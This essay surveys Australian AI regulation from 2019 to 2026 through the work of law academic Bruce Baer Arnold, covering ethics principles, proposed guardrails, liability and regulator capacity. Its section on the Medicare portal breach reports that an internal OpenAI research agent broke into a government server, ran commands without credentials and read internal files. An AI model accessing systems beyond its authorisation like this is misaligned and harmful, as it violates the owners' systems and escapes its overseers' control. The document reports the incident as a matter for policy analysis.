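# Bruce Baer Arnold on regulating artificial intelligence in Australia

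## Who Bruce Baer Arnold is and how Australia's AI policy developed

Bruce Baer Arnold is an associate professor of law at the University of Canberra who writes on privacy, regulation, new technologies and legal personhood (the ability to hold legal rights and duties, as humans and companies do). Arnold has commented on artificial intelligence during a long debate in the Australian government over whether to regulate the technology through voluntary principles or enforceable duties. From 2019 to 2025 ministers mostly chose voluntary principles. In July 2026 they announced mandatory standards, and they plan to bring legislation to Parliament in early 2027.

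AI policy is one of several interests for Arnold. The University of Canberra's staff profile lists Arnold's research fields as regulation, new technologies, security, personhood and data protection, with current work on neurotechnologies, identity crime, freedom of information and mandatory reporting. The newest publications on the profile, from April 2026, are chapters in a handbook on corporate psychopaths that Arnold co-edited. The profile also lists contributions to two parliamentary inquiries, one on an electoral and road safety bill (2023) and one on the integrity commission of the Australian Capital Territory (2025).

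Arnold worked on new technology in the private sector and the Australian Public Service before becoming an academic, according to *Bruce Baer Arnold*, an author page from the legal publisher LexisNexis. The page also lists membership of the board of the Australian Privacy Foundation. Parliamentary and law reform reports have quoted Arnold's submissions extensively. Arnold's profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, mentions a strong interest in AI and robotics, a seat on the editorial board of *Privacy Law Bulletin*, and articles in journals including *Melbourne University Law Review* and *Journal of Medical Ethics*.

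### The blog and the pieces on AI policy

Arnold also keeps a blog, "barnold law". Some posts argue a case in Arnold's own words, but many others consist of a linking phrase and a long extract from a report, a judgment or the abstract of someone else's article. Headings may also be borrowed, as with "Robot Rights?", an October 2025 post that took its title from the 2020 conference paper under discussion. A proposal in an extract therefore belongs to whoever wrote the quoted document, unless Arnold adds a remark, which may be only a word or two.

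Four posts bear directly on Australian policy:

- 5 April 2019: Arnold (2019), in *Australian AI Ethics Framework*, reproduced the summary of a government discussion paper on AI ethics and gave no verdict on it.
- 21 June 2019: Arnold (2019), in *AI Standards*, quoted at length from a discussion paper by Standards Australia, the national standards body. Arnold's only comment was that the paper was "very upbeat".
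- 25 July 2023: Arnold (2023), in *Safe and Responsible AI*, reproduced a submission to a government consultation by Graham Greenleaf, Andrew Mowbray and Philip Chung of the Australasian Legal Information Institute. The call in it for a Commonwealth "AI Framework Act" and an independent advisory board is theirs, not Arnold's.
- 19 December 2025: in a post headed "Productivity", Arnold quoted a report on data and digital technology on the day the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, released it.

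A post of 3 February 2026 quotes the second International AI Safety Report, which is not specifically about Australia. None of these posts gives Arnold's own view of the two most important measures of the period, the mandatory guardrails proposed in September 2024 and the National AI Plan of December 2025. The list is probably incomplete because Arnold publishes in many other places, and the lack of a stated view here is not evidence that Arnold approves or disapproves of either measure.

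### Soft law and binding regulation

The government was choosing between soft law and binding regulation. Soft law consists of principles, standards and guidance that no court or regulator can enforce on their own. Binding regulation consists of duties set by legislation, with a penalty or remedy for breach. A company does not break the law merely by disregarding a voluntary AI standard. But if its chatbot misleads customers, the company may well breach the Australian Consumer Law, which is binding and has no exception for software.

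Soft law can become binding. According to the law firm Dundas Lawyers, standards are voluntary unless legislation, regulation or a contract incorporates them. If a government department writes a voluntary standard into its purchasing contracts, the standard becomes enforceable against its suppliers, but not against anyone else.

Australian law has always applied to AI, even without a dedicated AI statute. The August 2026 guide to Australian AI law from Legal 500, a legal directory, covers privacy, consumer, copyright, discrimination and workplace statutes that already apply to AI systems. Lawyers call such statutes technology-neutral because they regulate conduct regardless of the tool used. The current dispute is whether Australia also needs legal duties specific to AI.

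### From ethics principles to the National AI Plan, 2019 to 2025

The sequence begins with the May 2018 federal budget, which funded research by Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency CSIRO. CSIRO's *AI Ethics Framework* records workshops in Sydney, Brisbane, Melbourne and Perth that year. The research led to a discussion paper by Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues (2019), *Artificial Intelligence*, which Arnold excerpted in April 2019. It offered eight draft principles and nine tools, including impact assessments, external review and avenues of appeal for people harmed by automated decisions. The paper presented the exercise as a way to apply existing laws and ethical principles to new technology, not to rewrite them. In November 2019 the government published the final AI Ethics Principles, a set of eight voluntary principles.

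More than three years later, from 1 June to 4 August 2023, the Australian Government consulted on a paper called *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, which sought views on whether the country had the right governance arrangements. In its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, published on 17 January 2024, the government said it was considering mandatory guardrails for AI development and use. In the meantime, it would work with industry on a voluntary safety standard and voluntary labelling of AI-generated material, and appoint expert advisers. Bentley (2024), in *Is a light touch regulation of AI in Australia feasible?*, linked the response to low public trust in AI.

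By then, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Regulating AI*, the federal government had recognised that voluntary compliance with the ethics principles might not be enough in high-risk settings, which would need effective regulation and enforcement.

On 5 September 2024 the government released two documents, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation*. One was a proposals paper setting out ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, meaning AI whose use could seriously harm people or their rights. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the guardrails would have required both developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) to take specific preventive steps throughout a system's life. The other was a Voluntary AI Safety Standard that closely matched the guardrails.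 Releasing both made sense as a transition, because companies could start on the voluntary version while Parliament prepared the compulsory one.

The mandatory guardrails never reached Parliament. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission advised against them in an interim report, favouring existing technology-neutral laws because it thought new rules might discourage innovation. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) treats that advice as part of a wider move away from regulation. In October 2025 the National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses adopt AI, issued its Guidance for AI Adoption. The guidance, which is again soft law, condensed the eight principles of 2019 and the ten voluntary standards of 2024 into six recommended practices.

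The National AI Plan followed on 2 December 2025 and turned away from a standalone AI law. Legal 500 summarises its three aims as capturing economic opportunities, sharing the benefits and keeping Australians safe. To keep Australians safe, the plan relied on existing statutes, with targeted amendments and guidance where needed. It also established an AI Safety Institute, which has since received $30 million, and placed a chief AI officer in every Commonwealth agency. The government has allocated $70 million to grants for developing local AI. The institute's model testing can inform a regulator, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to fix the problems it finds.

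### The turn to mandatory standards in 2026

The plan's approach lasted seven months. On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI in a speech at the University of Sydney (2026), calling them "Clear, consistent and mandatory". The same day, an Office of AI opened in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to design the standards and steer them into law. White & Case concluded that the government had reversed its position and now thought AI needed purpose-built regulation.

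That is right about the legal form, but the subject matter had also changed. The 2024 guardrails dealt with risky uses of AI wherever they occurred, whereas the July standards dealt first with data centres. In the official release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, *AI in Australia's interests*, the detailed duties fall on large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut consumption when the grid needs it and use as little water as possible. The government also promised that no company could train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. It included safety in a list of compliance matters and left its priorities for consumer safety to a later announcement.

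A consultation paper in September filled part of the gap. According to Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026), it covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and proposed safety conditions, including incident reporting, for training frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The government has also released draft bills on privacy and on a digital duty of care. Neely's title fairly describes the result, which is a set of separate obligations on separate timetables. Parliament set up a joint select committee on AI on 20 August; the date comes from a petition hosted by the campaign group GetUp.

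The next obligation to take effect comes from an amendment to privacy law. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies when they use computer programs and personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The duty also covers programs that do something substantially and directly related to such a decision. Neely notes, from the privacy regulator's guidance, that the rule still applies when a human reviews the output. The rule is binding and covers the everyday uses that the guardrails were meant to address, but it requires organisations only to disclose those uses, not to test a system before using it.

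### The Medicare portal breach

By the July speech, an incident had already occurred that would widen the government's plans, but nobody in Canberra knew of it. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) at the US company OpenAI was researching medical spending. It was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in Parliament. The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

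OpenAI later told the agency that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface, without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, other personal information or credentials.

The delays did more political damage than the data loss did. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its own staff knew of it. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials heard nine days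 after the email was sent.

A duty to notify the government quickly would have shortened the 29 days, but not the nine days inside the government or the eight weeks before OpenAI documented the breach. Those eight weeks depended on how closely the company watched its own agents.

The government began a rapid review of its arrangements in late September. On 25 September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that the new laws might include compulsory breach reporting. The fuller response came on 10 November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach mandatory safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly. The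 AI Safety Institute would carry out these checks. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, developers would also have to assess risks, maintain security controls from development through deployment and make continuing disclosures about their safety frameworks.

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is for agencies to consider criminal law reforms, including a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that causes harm and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Accepting that recommendation commits ministers only to examine the offence. The existing law may have a gap in this area. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, and Albanese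 gave no direct answer when a reporter asked whether that was why OpenAI had avoided charges. He called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. OpenAI has apologised for the breach and for its slow response.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models and investigate incidents. As of early December 2026, the government has withheld the full review, apparently on national security grounds, and has not said how large the penalties will be. The regulator and the duties it would enforce still require legislation, which is planned for 2027.

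## Voluntary principles or binding law

Arnold posted the summary of the AI ethics discussion paper on 5 April 2019, the day the government released it. Arnold wrote only a clause noting that comments were due in May and a short transition between two extracts. The rest came from the paper, by Dawson and colleagues, which listed nine tools for applying its draft principles: impact assessments, internal or external review, risk assessments, best practice guidelines, industry standards, collaboration between companies and universities, monitoring, avenues of appeal, and consultation. Organisations could choose whichever tools suited them, so offering avenues of appeal was optional.

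### How the principles changed

Five of the draft principles kept the same subject and similar names in the final list of November 2019, but the others changed or disappeared.

| Draft principle, April 2019 | Closest match in the final list |
|---|---|
| Generates net benefits | Human, societal and environmental wellbeing |
| Do no harm | Reliability and safety |
| Regulatory and legal compliance | None |
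| Privacy protection | Privacy protection and security |
| Fairness | Fairness |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
| Contestability | Contestability |
| Accountability | Accountability, now with human oversight |
| None | Human-centred values |

The final principles also use weaker language than the draft. Seven of the eight draft principles used "must", but the headline wording of the final eight, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), uses "should". The draft called for a way to challenge an algorithm whenever it affected a person, while the final list calls for one only when the effect is significant. The final version also drops the draft's mention of accountability for unintended effects. However, it does say that systems with a significant impact on someone's rights should be open to external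 review.

Dropping "regulatory and legal compliance" changed nobody's legal obligations, since existing law applied to AI either way. A voluntary principle of obeying the law was also odd, because it could make compliance look optional. But dropping it removed from the guidance an instruction for developers to check the law. The final list mentions the law mainly in the notes on fairness, which say that AI decisions should comply with anti-discrimination laws.

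The draft's instruction was less useful because the discussion paper containing it misdescribed privacy law, so a developer could have followed the paper's advice in good faith and still broken the law. Salinger Privacy (2019), a consultancy run by the former New South Wales deputy privacy commissioner Anna Johnston, published a joint submission listing the errors. The most serious was to treat consent as the main legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one of several exceptions to the legal limits on use, and Johnston and two co-authors thought it probably the least useful one for AI. If a hospital collects records to treat patients, for example, training a model on them is a secondary use, which the law prohibits unless an exception applies. Asking everyone in a large dataset for consent is rarely practical. The likeliest exception is for research, which requires an ethics review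 that the discussion paper did not mention.

The department didn't correct the errors. In an update that November, Johnston complained that it had stopped discussing the law and published "motherhood statements" instead. The complaint is fair, since the final privacy principle is that AI systems should respect privacy rights, and the only technique suggested is anonymising data.

### What Arnold has said about these measures

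Arnold is not known to have published an assessment of the AI Ethics Principles, the 2023 consultation or the mandatory guardrails. Arnold's "very upbeat" remark about the Standards Australia paper suggests some scepticism about its tone, but doesn't show whether Arnold thought standards should be compulsory.

The published submissions provide little of the missing information. Arnold was not one of the three people who wrote the Salinger Privacy submission or the eleven specialists who endorsed it. Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information* lists 245 submissions to a 2024 Senate inquiry on AI. Arnold's name does not appear in the list, but nine submitters' names are withheld and one submission is confidential.

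It is not clear whether Arnold responded to either of the government's own consultations. The 2023 consultation drew more than 500 submissions, and the department had published 448 of them when the law firm HSF Kramer (2023) described the response. About a fifth came from people writing in a personal capacity, according to the Australian Government. The guardrails paper drew more than 300 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*, and not every author agreed to publication. Arnold may also have helped an organisation write a submission under its own name.

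### The 2024 guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed the guardrails in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which reported an "overwhelming view" in the previous year's submissions that voluntary principles were no longer enough for high-risk AI. The paper added that Australia regulates how organisations develop gene and nuclear technologies, but has few rules on how they develop AI. Most of the laws that apply to AI deal with harm after it happens, whereas the guardrails were meant to prevent it.

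They would have applied to two categories of high-risk AI. The first was AI with a known or foreseeable use that could do serious harm. The paper proposed a set of considerations for deciding which uses qualified:

- harm to a person's human rights
- harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- legal effects on a person, or effects of similar significance
- harm to groups, including the collective rights of cultural groups
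- harm to the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law
- how severe and widespread any of these harms would be.

Planning parcel deliveries or monitoring the weather would normally be low-risk, and the paper proposed to leave such uses alone. The second category was general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use or adapt for many tasks. The law firm Sparke Helmore explains in its summary of the proposal that people can apply these models in settings their makers never planned for, so some of the risks are unforeseeable.

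Such considerations can cover uses nobody has thought of yet, but they leave companies unsure whether the law applies to them. The European Union's AI Act relies more on a list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment.

For both categories, the ten guardrails would have required developers and deployers to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, including a plan for complying with regulation
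2. identify and reduce risks
3. secure the system and manage the quality and origin of its data
4. test the system, and monitor it once it is in use
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, interacts with them or generates content
7. give affected people a way to challenge the system's use or its results
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain
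9. keep records that allow outsiders to check compliance
10. carry out conformity assessments, which are formal checks that a system meets the guardrails.

Several of these turn the ethics principles into duties. The first also brings back something close to the legal compliance principle that the government dropped in 2019. The record and conformity assessment requirements are a bigger departure, because they would let an outsider check whether a company had done what it said.

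The paper offered three ways to put the guardrails into law. A domain-specific approach would add them to existing statutes one at a time, so each regulator would enforce them in its own field. Framework legislation would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, and Parliament would then amend other statutes to give them effect. An Australian AI Act would apply the guardrails across the economy through a single law.

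The domain-specific approach changes existing law the least, but it could produce different rules in different industries and leave gaps between them. Framework legislation would fix the inconsistency, though it would still depend on existing regulators and be limited by their powers. An AI Act could cover everything but might duplicate duties companies already have. The Human Technology Institute (2024), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, urged the government to build on existing laws and enforcement mechanisms whichever option it chose.

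### A rejected job applicant

A hypothetical case, not taken from Arnold or the department, shows what the choice would mean in practice. A woman applies for a supervisor's job at a large private company. The company has bought software that scores résumés, marks down gaps in employment and rejects every application below a cut-off. She spent two years out of work caring for a child, and she receives a rejection within minutes, without a reason.

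Problems like this have occurred. The department's 2024 paper cites an AI hiring program that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men.

Under the AI Ethics Principles, the applicant could ask whether AI had made the decision, what the key factors were and how to challenge the result. The company could ignore all three questions without breaking the law. If it had publicly promised to follow the principles, she might be able to argue that the promise was misleading, but that would not reopen her application.

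Under the mandatory guardrails, the screening tool would probably have counted as high-risk, since it can discriminate and deny someone a job. The company would have had to tell the applicant about the AI, give her a way to challenge the decision and keep a person able to intervene. It would also have had to make sure the tool was tested before using it. A competent test would compare the results for men and women, and might have exposed the penalty for career gaps before she applied.

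The guardrails did not guarantee her compensation. Whether she could sue would have depended on the legislation. The Human Technology Institute discussed both a new cause of action (a legal ground for suing) and enforcement by regulators.

Existing law gives the applicant a remedy but little information. The Sex Discrimination Act 1984 prohibits indirect discrimination in recruitment, including apparently neutral requirements that disadvantage women and are not reasonable in the circumstances. The company would have to prove that its penalty for career gaps was reasonable. She could complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which tries to settle complaints but cannot rule on them. If that failed, she could go to a federal court, which can award compensation.

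First, though, she would have to show that the penalty existed and that it disadvantaged women, having seen only her own rejection. The Privacy Act lets her request the personal information the company holds about her. But the company can withhold evaluative information connected with a commercially sensitive decision-making process, and it may well argue that a résumé score qualifies. The new disclosure rule will give her only a general statement in the company's privacy policy.

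The guardrails would therefore have supplied much of what her discrimination claim lacks, because test results and records could show how the tool treated women. Discrimination law could then provide the remedy, so the choice between existing and new law is less stark than the public debate often suggests.

### Enforcing existing law, or passing an AI Act

Monique Mann, then a senior lecturer at Deakin University who had also endorsed the Salinger Privacy submission, argued in November 2019 that the government should enforce existing laws. In an interview reported by Sadler in *Govt AI ethics ignore our laws*, Mann called the ethics framework "fluffy" and warned of "ethics-washing", in which companies use ethical language to make harmful practices look respectable and to avoid regulation. Mann said that privacy, data protection and consumer laws already applied to AI, and that the money for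 AI ethics should have gone to enforcing them and to funding regulators better, including the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which enforces the Privacy Act.

Mann was right about the lack of enforceability, as the job applicant's three unanswered questions show. The point about money is weaker. According to a clarification to Sadler's article, only a small portion of the almost $30 million in funding went to the ethics framework and most went to research grants, so cancelling the framework would have paid for little extra enforcement. Enforcement also can't help much when nobody outside the company can see how a system works, which is the starting point of the case for new law.

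Santow, Davis and Farthing (2023) suggested in *Do we need a new law for AI?* that Australia first try enforcing its existing laws, but they also called regulation of AI crucial and reform urgent for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

Supporters of an AI Act think enforcement alone will leave too much uncovered. The 2024 Senate inquiry committee recommended dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk AI in its final report, which includes the chapter *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* (Parliament of Australia). In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) agreed with the government that neither the current laws nor the systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose. It is also difficult in practice to work out which laws apply. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, this depends on the use, data, parties and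 industry involved, how an organisation deploys the system, and the system's effects. A rejected job applicant, unlike a large employer, probably can't pay a lawyer to work through these factors.

Salinger Privacy's *Submission re Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023) draws on two decades of experience with privacy impact assessments, which organisations use to check a project's effect on privacy. The consultancy concluded that a risk-based approach to AI would work only if legislation required it and a regulator oversaw it effectively. That supports binding duties, though not necessarily a single AI Act, since Parliament could add the same duties to existing statutes.

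The submission by Greenleaf, Mowbray and Chung that Arnold reproduced in July 2023 falls between these positions. Their proposed AI Framework Act would regulate particular applications rather than "AI generally", place conditions on the use of particular technologies and leave research alone. At first, the regulatory structure would cover only the most dangerous applications, but transparency would be compulsory for every AI application that affects people or organisations in Australia. The narrow start would limit the cost to business, and the transparency requirement would still give the job applicant some of the information she needs.

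The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), recommends AI-specific law only as a last resort and only for particular uses of AI. It supports such law only where governments cannot adapt existing rules well enough to deal with the harm and technology-neutral rules are either impractical or inadequate. The Commission named the EU's AI Act and the mandatory guardrails as examples of such regulation. One of its commissioners, King (2024), had made a similar case in *The best way to regulate AI might be not to specifically regulate*, soon after the government released the guardrails. King nevertheless counted algorithmic decisions that people cannot appeal among the risks of AI.

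The Commission's best argument is that reviewers should ask how much more harm AI causes in a given use than current practice does. Human recruiters also penalise career gaps, and a law that covered only software would leave their decisions untouched. The Commission's economic argument is weaker because it estimates what AI could add to the economy, not what the guardrails would cost. It expects AI to raise multifactor productivity, which measures how efficiently the economy uses labour and capital together, by more than 2.3% over a decade, with considerable uncertainty.

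The Productivity Commission's approach still involves changing the law. It told the government to finish, publish and act on its reviews of gaps in the law, and to start any missing reviews immediately. It also recommended a new privacy duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, with appropriate resources for the Information Commissioner's office to support the change. In an earlier paper, the Commission said that effective regulation of AI needs regulators with enough resources and skills. Mann agrees on that point but wanted stricter enforcement to restrain companies, while the Commission is more worried about discouraging them.

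The approach depends on governments finishing the reviews and fixing the gaps. Bello y Villarino and Fraser doubted that they would in *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point*, pointing to many stalled and half-finished reforms. They said the government seemed to expect courts, agencies, businesses and individuals to fit old laws to new technology by themselves. The criticism is strong, because a policy of "existing law first" can easily end with no new law. Of the positions here, a narrow set of binding duties to test, disclose and keep records, enforced alongside existing law, would do the most for someone like the job applicant. The July 2026 standards deal first with data centres, not recruitment software.

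Arnold's stated views do not fit clearly into any of these camps. In *Productivity*, Arnold (2025) reproduced the Commission's last-resort advice two years after posting the call for a framework Act, and commented on neither. The two documents recommend opposite starting points, so posting them does not show which Arnold prefers.

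## Who answers for harm, and whether regulators can enforce the law

A legal duty helps someone injured by an AI system only if an identifiable person or body is accountable for what the system does and a court or regulator can make them put it right. The 2019 principles and the 2024 guardrails both dealt with accountability, but neither settled who would compensate an injured person.

### From developer to deployer to the person harmed

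In the simplest case, a developer builds a system, a deployer uses it and a third person is harmed, but the chain is often longer. For example, a hospital might buy software that reads chest scans, which the software company built on a general-purpose model from an overseas laboratory. If the software misses a tumour, the hospital may argue that it relied on a product it could not inspect. The software company may reply that the hospital skipped the radiologist's check required by the instructions, and the laboratory may say that it never sold a medical product. All three claims could be true, and the patient has to work out who was at fault without having seen the contracts or the test results.

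The question of who answers for harm is older than modern AI. In *AI & Liability*, the law firm Mallesons describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave cancer patients at least six fatal or near-fatal doses in the 1980s. A coding error and the machine's design were both partly to blame, and upgrades at various hospitals introduced further faults. Lawyers still debate how to divide the liability.

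According to Mallesons, Australia has no general statute on liability for damage caused by AI, although legislators have dealt with particular forms such as autonomous cars and drones. An injured person must usually rely on general law. A negligence claim requires proof that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. The Australian Consumer Law makes manufacturers liable for goods with safety defects without proof of carelessness, and it counts software as goods. But a manufacturer has a defence if the defect did not exist at the time of supply, or if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific and technical knowledge of the day. The first defence is hard to assess when software changes with every update, and manufacturers may try the second when they cannot fully explain a model's outputs. Nguyen's (2026) *Sydney Law Review* article,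 *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, is devoted to the subject.

Specialists also disagree about how strict the liability rules for AI should be. Juan Diaz-Granados of Australian Catholic University sorts AI systems into four zones by risk and benefit. The university's summary, *Who's at fault when AI is in the dock?*, argues that the law should not penalise faults too severely in systems developed for the common good, because that would punish innovation. This is more persuasive for fines than for compensation, since a patient's losses are the same whatever the developer's motives. The government's final report on AI in health care acknowledged that existing legislation was not fully equipped for the technology, according to Barry Nilsson's *When machines malpractice* (2025).

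Having one company build and run an AI system does not guarantee accountability either. OpenAI had built and run the agent in the Medicare portal breach, yet it was unclear whether anyone had broken Australian law.

### Legal personhood and "Turing's People"

If no human or company is clearly responsible for a system, the law could in theory hold the system itself responsible by giving it legal personhood. Arnold has written about personhood at length, though not as a solution to this problem. In *Turing's People*, an article in the *Canberra Law Review*, Arnold and Gough (2017) discuss personhood through films, including *Ex Machina*, *WarGames*, *RoboCop* and *Forbidden Planet*. They start by observing that many people understand personhood, and by extension law, through popular culture. Films help people without training in law, philosophy or computing make sense of humanoid robots and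 AI.

Arnold and Gough find that popular culture has an uncertain grasp of legal personhood but still prompts useful thought about the differences between humans, other animals, corporations and "new artificial persons". They expect those differences to cause legal and cultural disputes. They write in their abstract that evolving AI raises questions about the rights, responsibilities and regulation of artificial entities that are "independent rather than autonomous". In the abstract, they neither recommend making AI a legal person nor propose a rule for dividing liability between developers, deployers and users.

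The comparison with corporations suggests an argument about liability, though this is an inference that Arnold and Gough do not draw there. A company can answer for harm because a court can order it to pay from its assets and a regulator can pursue its directors. An AI system with legal personhood would have neither assets nor directors unless legislation forced someone to supply them. Its developer could then blame a defendant with no money. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Of, For, and By the People*, judging that the difficulty of holding "electronic persons" accountable outweighs the moral interests that personhood might protect.

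Birhane and van Dijk, whose paper Arnold excerpted in *Robot Rights?* (2025), deny that robots are the kind of thing that could have rights.

### Weak watchdogs: facial recognition

Arnold has been much more outspoken about regulator capacity, meaning the powers, money, staff, expertise and independence a regulator needs to enforce the law. The earliest of his three relevant works concerns facial recognition. In October 2017 Australia's federal, state and territory leaders agreed to share biometric data, including driver licence photographs. In *Let's face it, we'll be no safer with a national facial recognition database*, Arnold (2017) called the sharing unnecessary and costly, and denied that it would save anyone from terrorism.

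In the article, Arnold complained that nobody outside government could tell which officials would have access to the images or what would prevent misuse. Police and other officials, Arnold noted, had previously searched law enforcement databases to help criminals or stalk former partners. Malcolm Turnbull, then prime minister, had said that the matching would not involve live security cameras. Arnold doubted that this limit would last, because Australian surveillance powers had tended to expand step by step. Arnold also did not expect privacy regulators to stop the expansion, since some jurisdictions had none and the national regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), was short of resources and had faced threats of closure.

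Arnold's proposed remedy was "meaningful consultation" about official schemes that erode rights. This is modest given how serious he considered the problems. Consultation can improve a scheme before it starts, but it does not give a regulator the staff to inspect it five years later.

Arnold did not present the article as a comment on AI regulation, but its argument applies to AI with little change because modern face matching is a form of AI. Later events support part of the argument. In August 2026 the New South Wales government planned to add its driver licence images to the national database, under legislation that would also expand police powers, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *NSW to Join National Facial Recognition Database, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026). Arnold predicted this kind of expansion of police powers, but the proposal came almost nine years after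 the leaders' agreement, and in a bill that members of parliament can debate and amend.

### Industry funding: medical devices

Arnold and Wendy Bonython, then his colleague at the University of Canberra, criticised the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, in more detail. They wrote after a series of device failures, above all pelvic mesh, an implant that seriously injured thousands of Australian women. In *The past keeps happening. We need to do something about it*, published by Health Voices, they argued that the TGA responded slowly, often after harm had become embarrassingly public, and relied too readily on information from overseas counterparts. The TGA is funded by industry fees, and they also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to supervise.

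They proposed several remedies:

- a TGA separate from the Health Department that reports directly to Parliament
- funding based on what the regulator needs, not on recovering its operating costs
- staff with expertise in connected devices as well as traditional stents and joints
- a national register of all implantable devices, which manufacturers could pay for
- compulsory disclosure of conflicts of interest by practitioners, service providers and manufacturers.

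Bonython and Arnold made the funding argument to a Senate inquiry and asked it to investigate the legal immunity that protects the TGA from negligence claims. The Border Mail's *Australia's health watchdog accused of too close relationship with industry* quotes Bonython alone as saying that the immunity "removes any incentive towards carefulness". She also called underfunding a device regulator a "false economy", because the public pays for its failures through Medicare, disability support and lost productivity.

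The TGA "totally rejected" the charge. It said that industry had no say in how it spent the fees, that more than 20 years of the arrangement had produced no evidence of capture, and that overseas regulators relied on similar funding. The last point is a fair reply to any suggestion that industry fees alone prove capture. But the TGA's enforcement on mesh was weak, whatever the cause. By 2013 an internal TGA report had acknowledged that its reporting system received only 10–20% of adverse events, because it depended on manufacturers to report them. Failing to report was a crime, yet The Border Mail found that the TGA had not prosecuted any mesh manufacturer for it.

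Bonython and Arnold asked for a register covering every implant, and the government has adopted part of that proposal. The TGA describes a Commonwealth-funded registry for pelvic floor procedures, announced in April 2019, that covers mesh devices for certain conditions.

Their argument applies directly to AI in medical devices, because the TGA regulates those too. Extending it to other AI is an inference they did not make in this work, but the reporting problem is similar. A government that learns of AI incidents mainly from the companies responsible will miss those that the companies fail to notice or choose not to report. A register of high-risk systems would help investigators find everyone who uses a faulty one, as a device register helps doctors find patients with a faulty implant. An AI register would also have to record versions, because a developer can alter an AI system overnight,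 unlike an implant.

### A timid regulator: the 2023 privacy review

Arnold criticised the OAIC most harshly in February 2023, after the Attorney-General released a review of the Privacy Act. In *Government's privacy review has some strong recommendations* (2023), which the Australian Privacy Foundation republished, Arnold called the regulator "under-resourced, under-skilled and slow to act" and said that recent data breaches at the telecommunications company Optus and the health insurer Medibank had exposed its failure. Arnold also blamed a "timid corporate culture" and a habit of reading the law from the viewpoint of the organisations it regulates. More money could fix the delays and the lack of resources and skills, but would not necessarily change the regulator's culture or how it reads the law.

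Arnold considered the review's proposals "practical, necessary and overdue", and wanted the government to legislate instead of consulting again. (The article counts 30 proposals, but the review made 116.) Two of the proposals would let people go to court themselves: a privacy tort, which is a right to sue over a serious invasion of privacy, and a "direct right of action" under the Privacy Act. Arnold observed that the second implicitly made up for the OAIC's weakness. He worried that other proposals would perpetuate that weakness because they depended on the OAIC's guidelines and standards.

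Here Arnold mentioned AI as one of the challenges that made it necessary to update the Act. The objection to relying on the OAIC therefore applies to AI wherever a system uses personal information. Arnold doesn't say so, but one can infer from the article that the private right to sue is a weaker remedy for AI than for a data breach, because a person harmed by AI is less likely to know it than a customer whose records appear online. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that an algorithm marked her down.

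### Which privacy reforms became law

The government agreed to 38 of the Privacy Act Review's 116 proposals in 2023, according to PwC's *2023 Government Response to the Privacy Act Review Report*. Parliament passed a first set of reforms in 2024, including the disclosure rule for automated decisions. The privacy tort took effect on 10 June 2025, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *Digital Bytes* (2025). The OAIC can now hold public inquiries and develop binding codes, according to the Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer guide.

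The first set did not include the direct right of action. In a brief from around the start of 2026, the OAIC still listed a second set as future work led by the Attorney-General's Department, and the government has since released only a draft privacy bill. Arnold's 2023 prediction of further delay was therefore partly right. People can now sue over serious invasions of privacy, but for ordinary breaches of the Act they still depend mainly on the regulator.

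### The privacy regulator's record in 2025 and 2026

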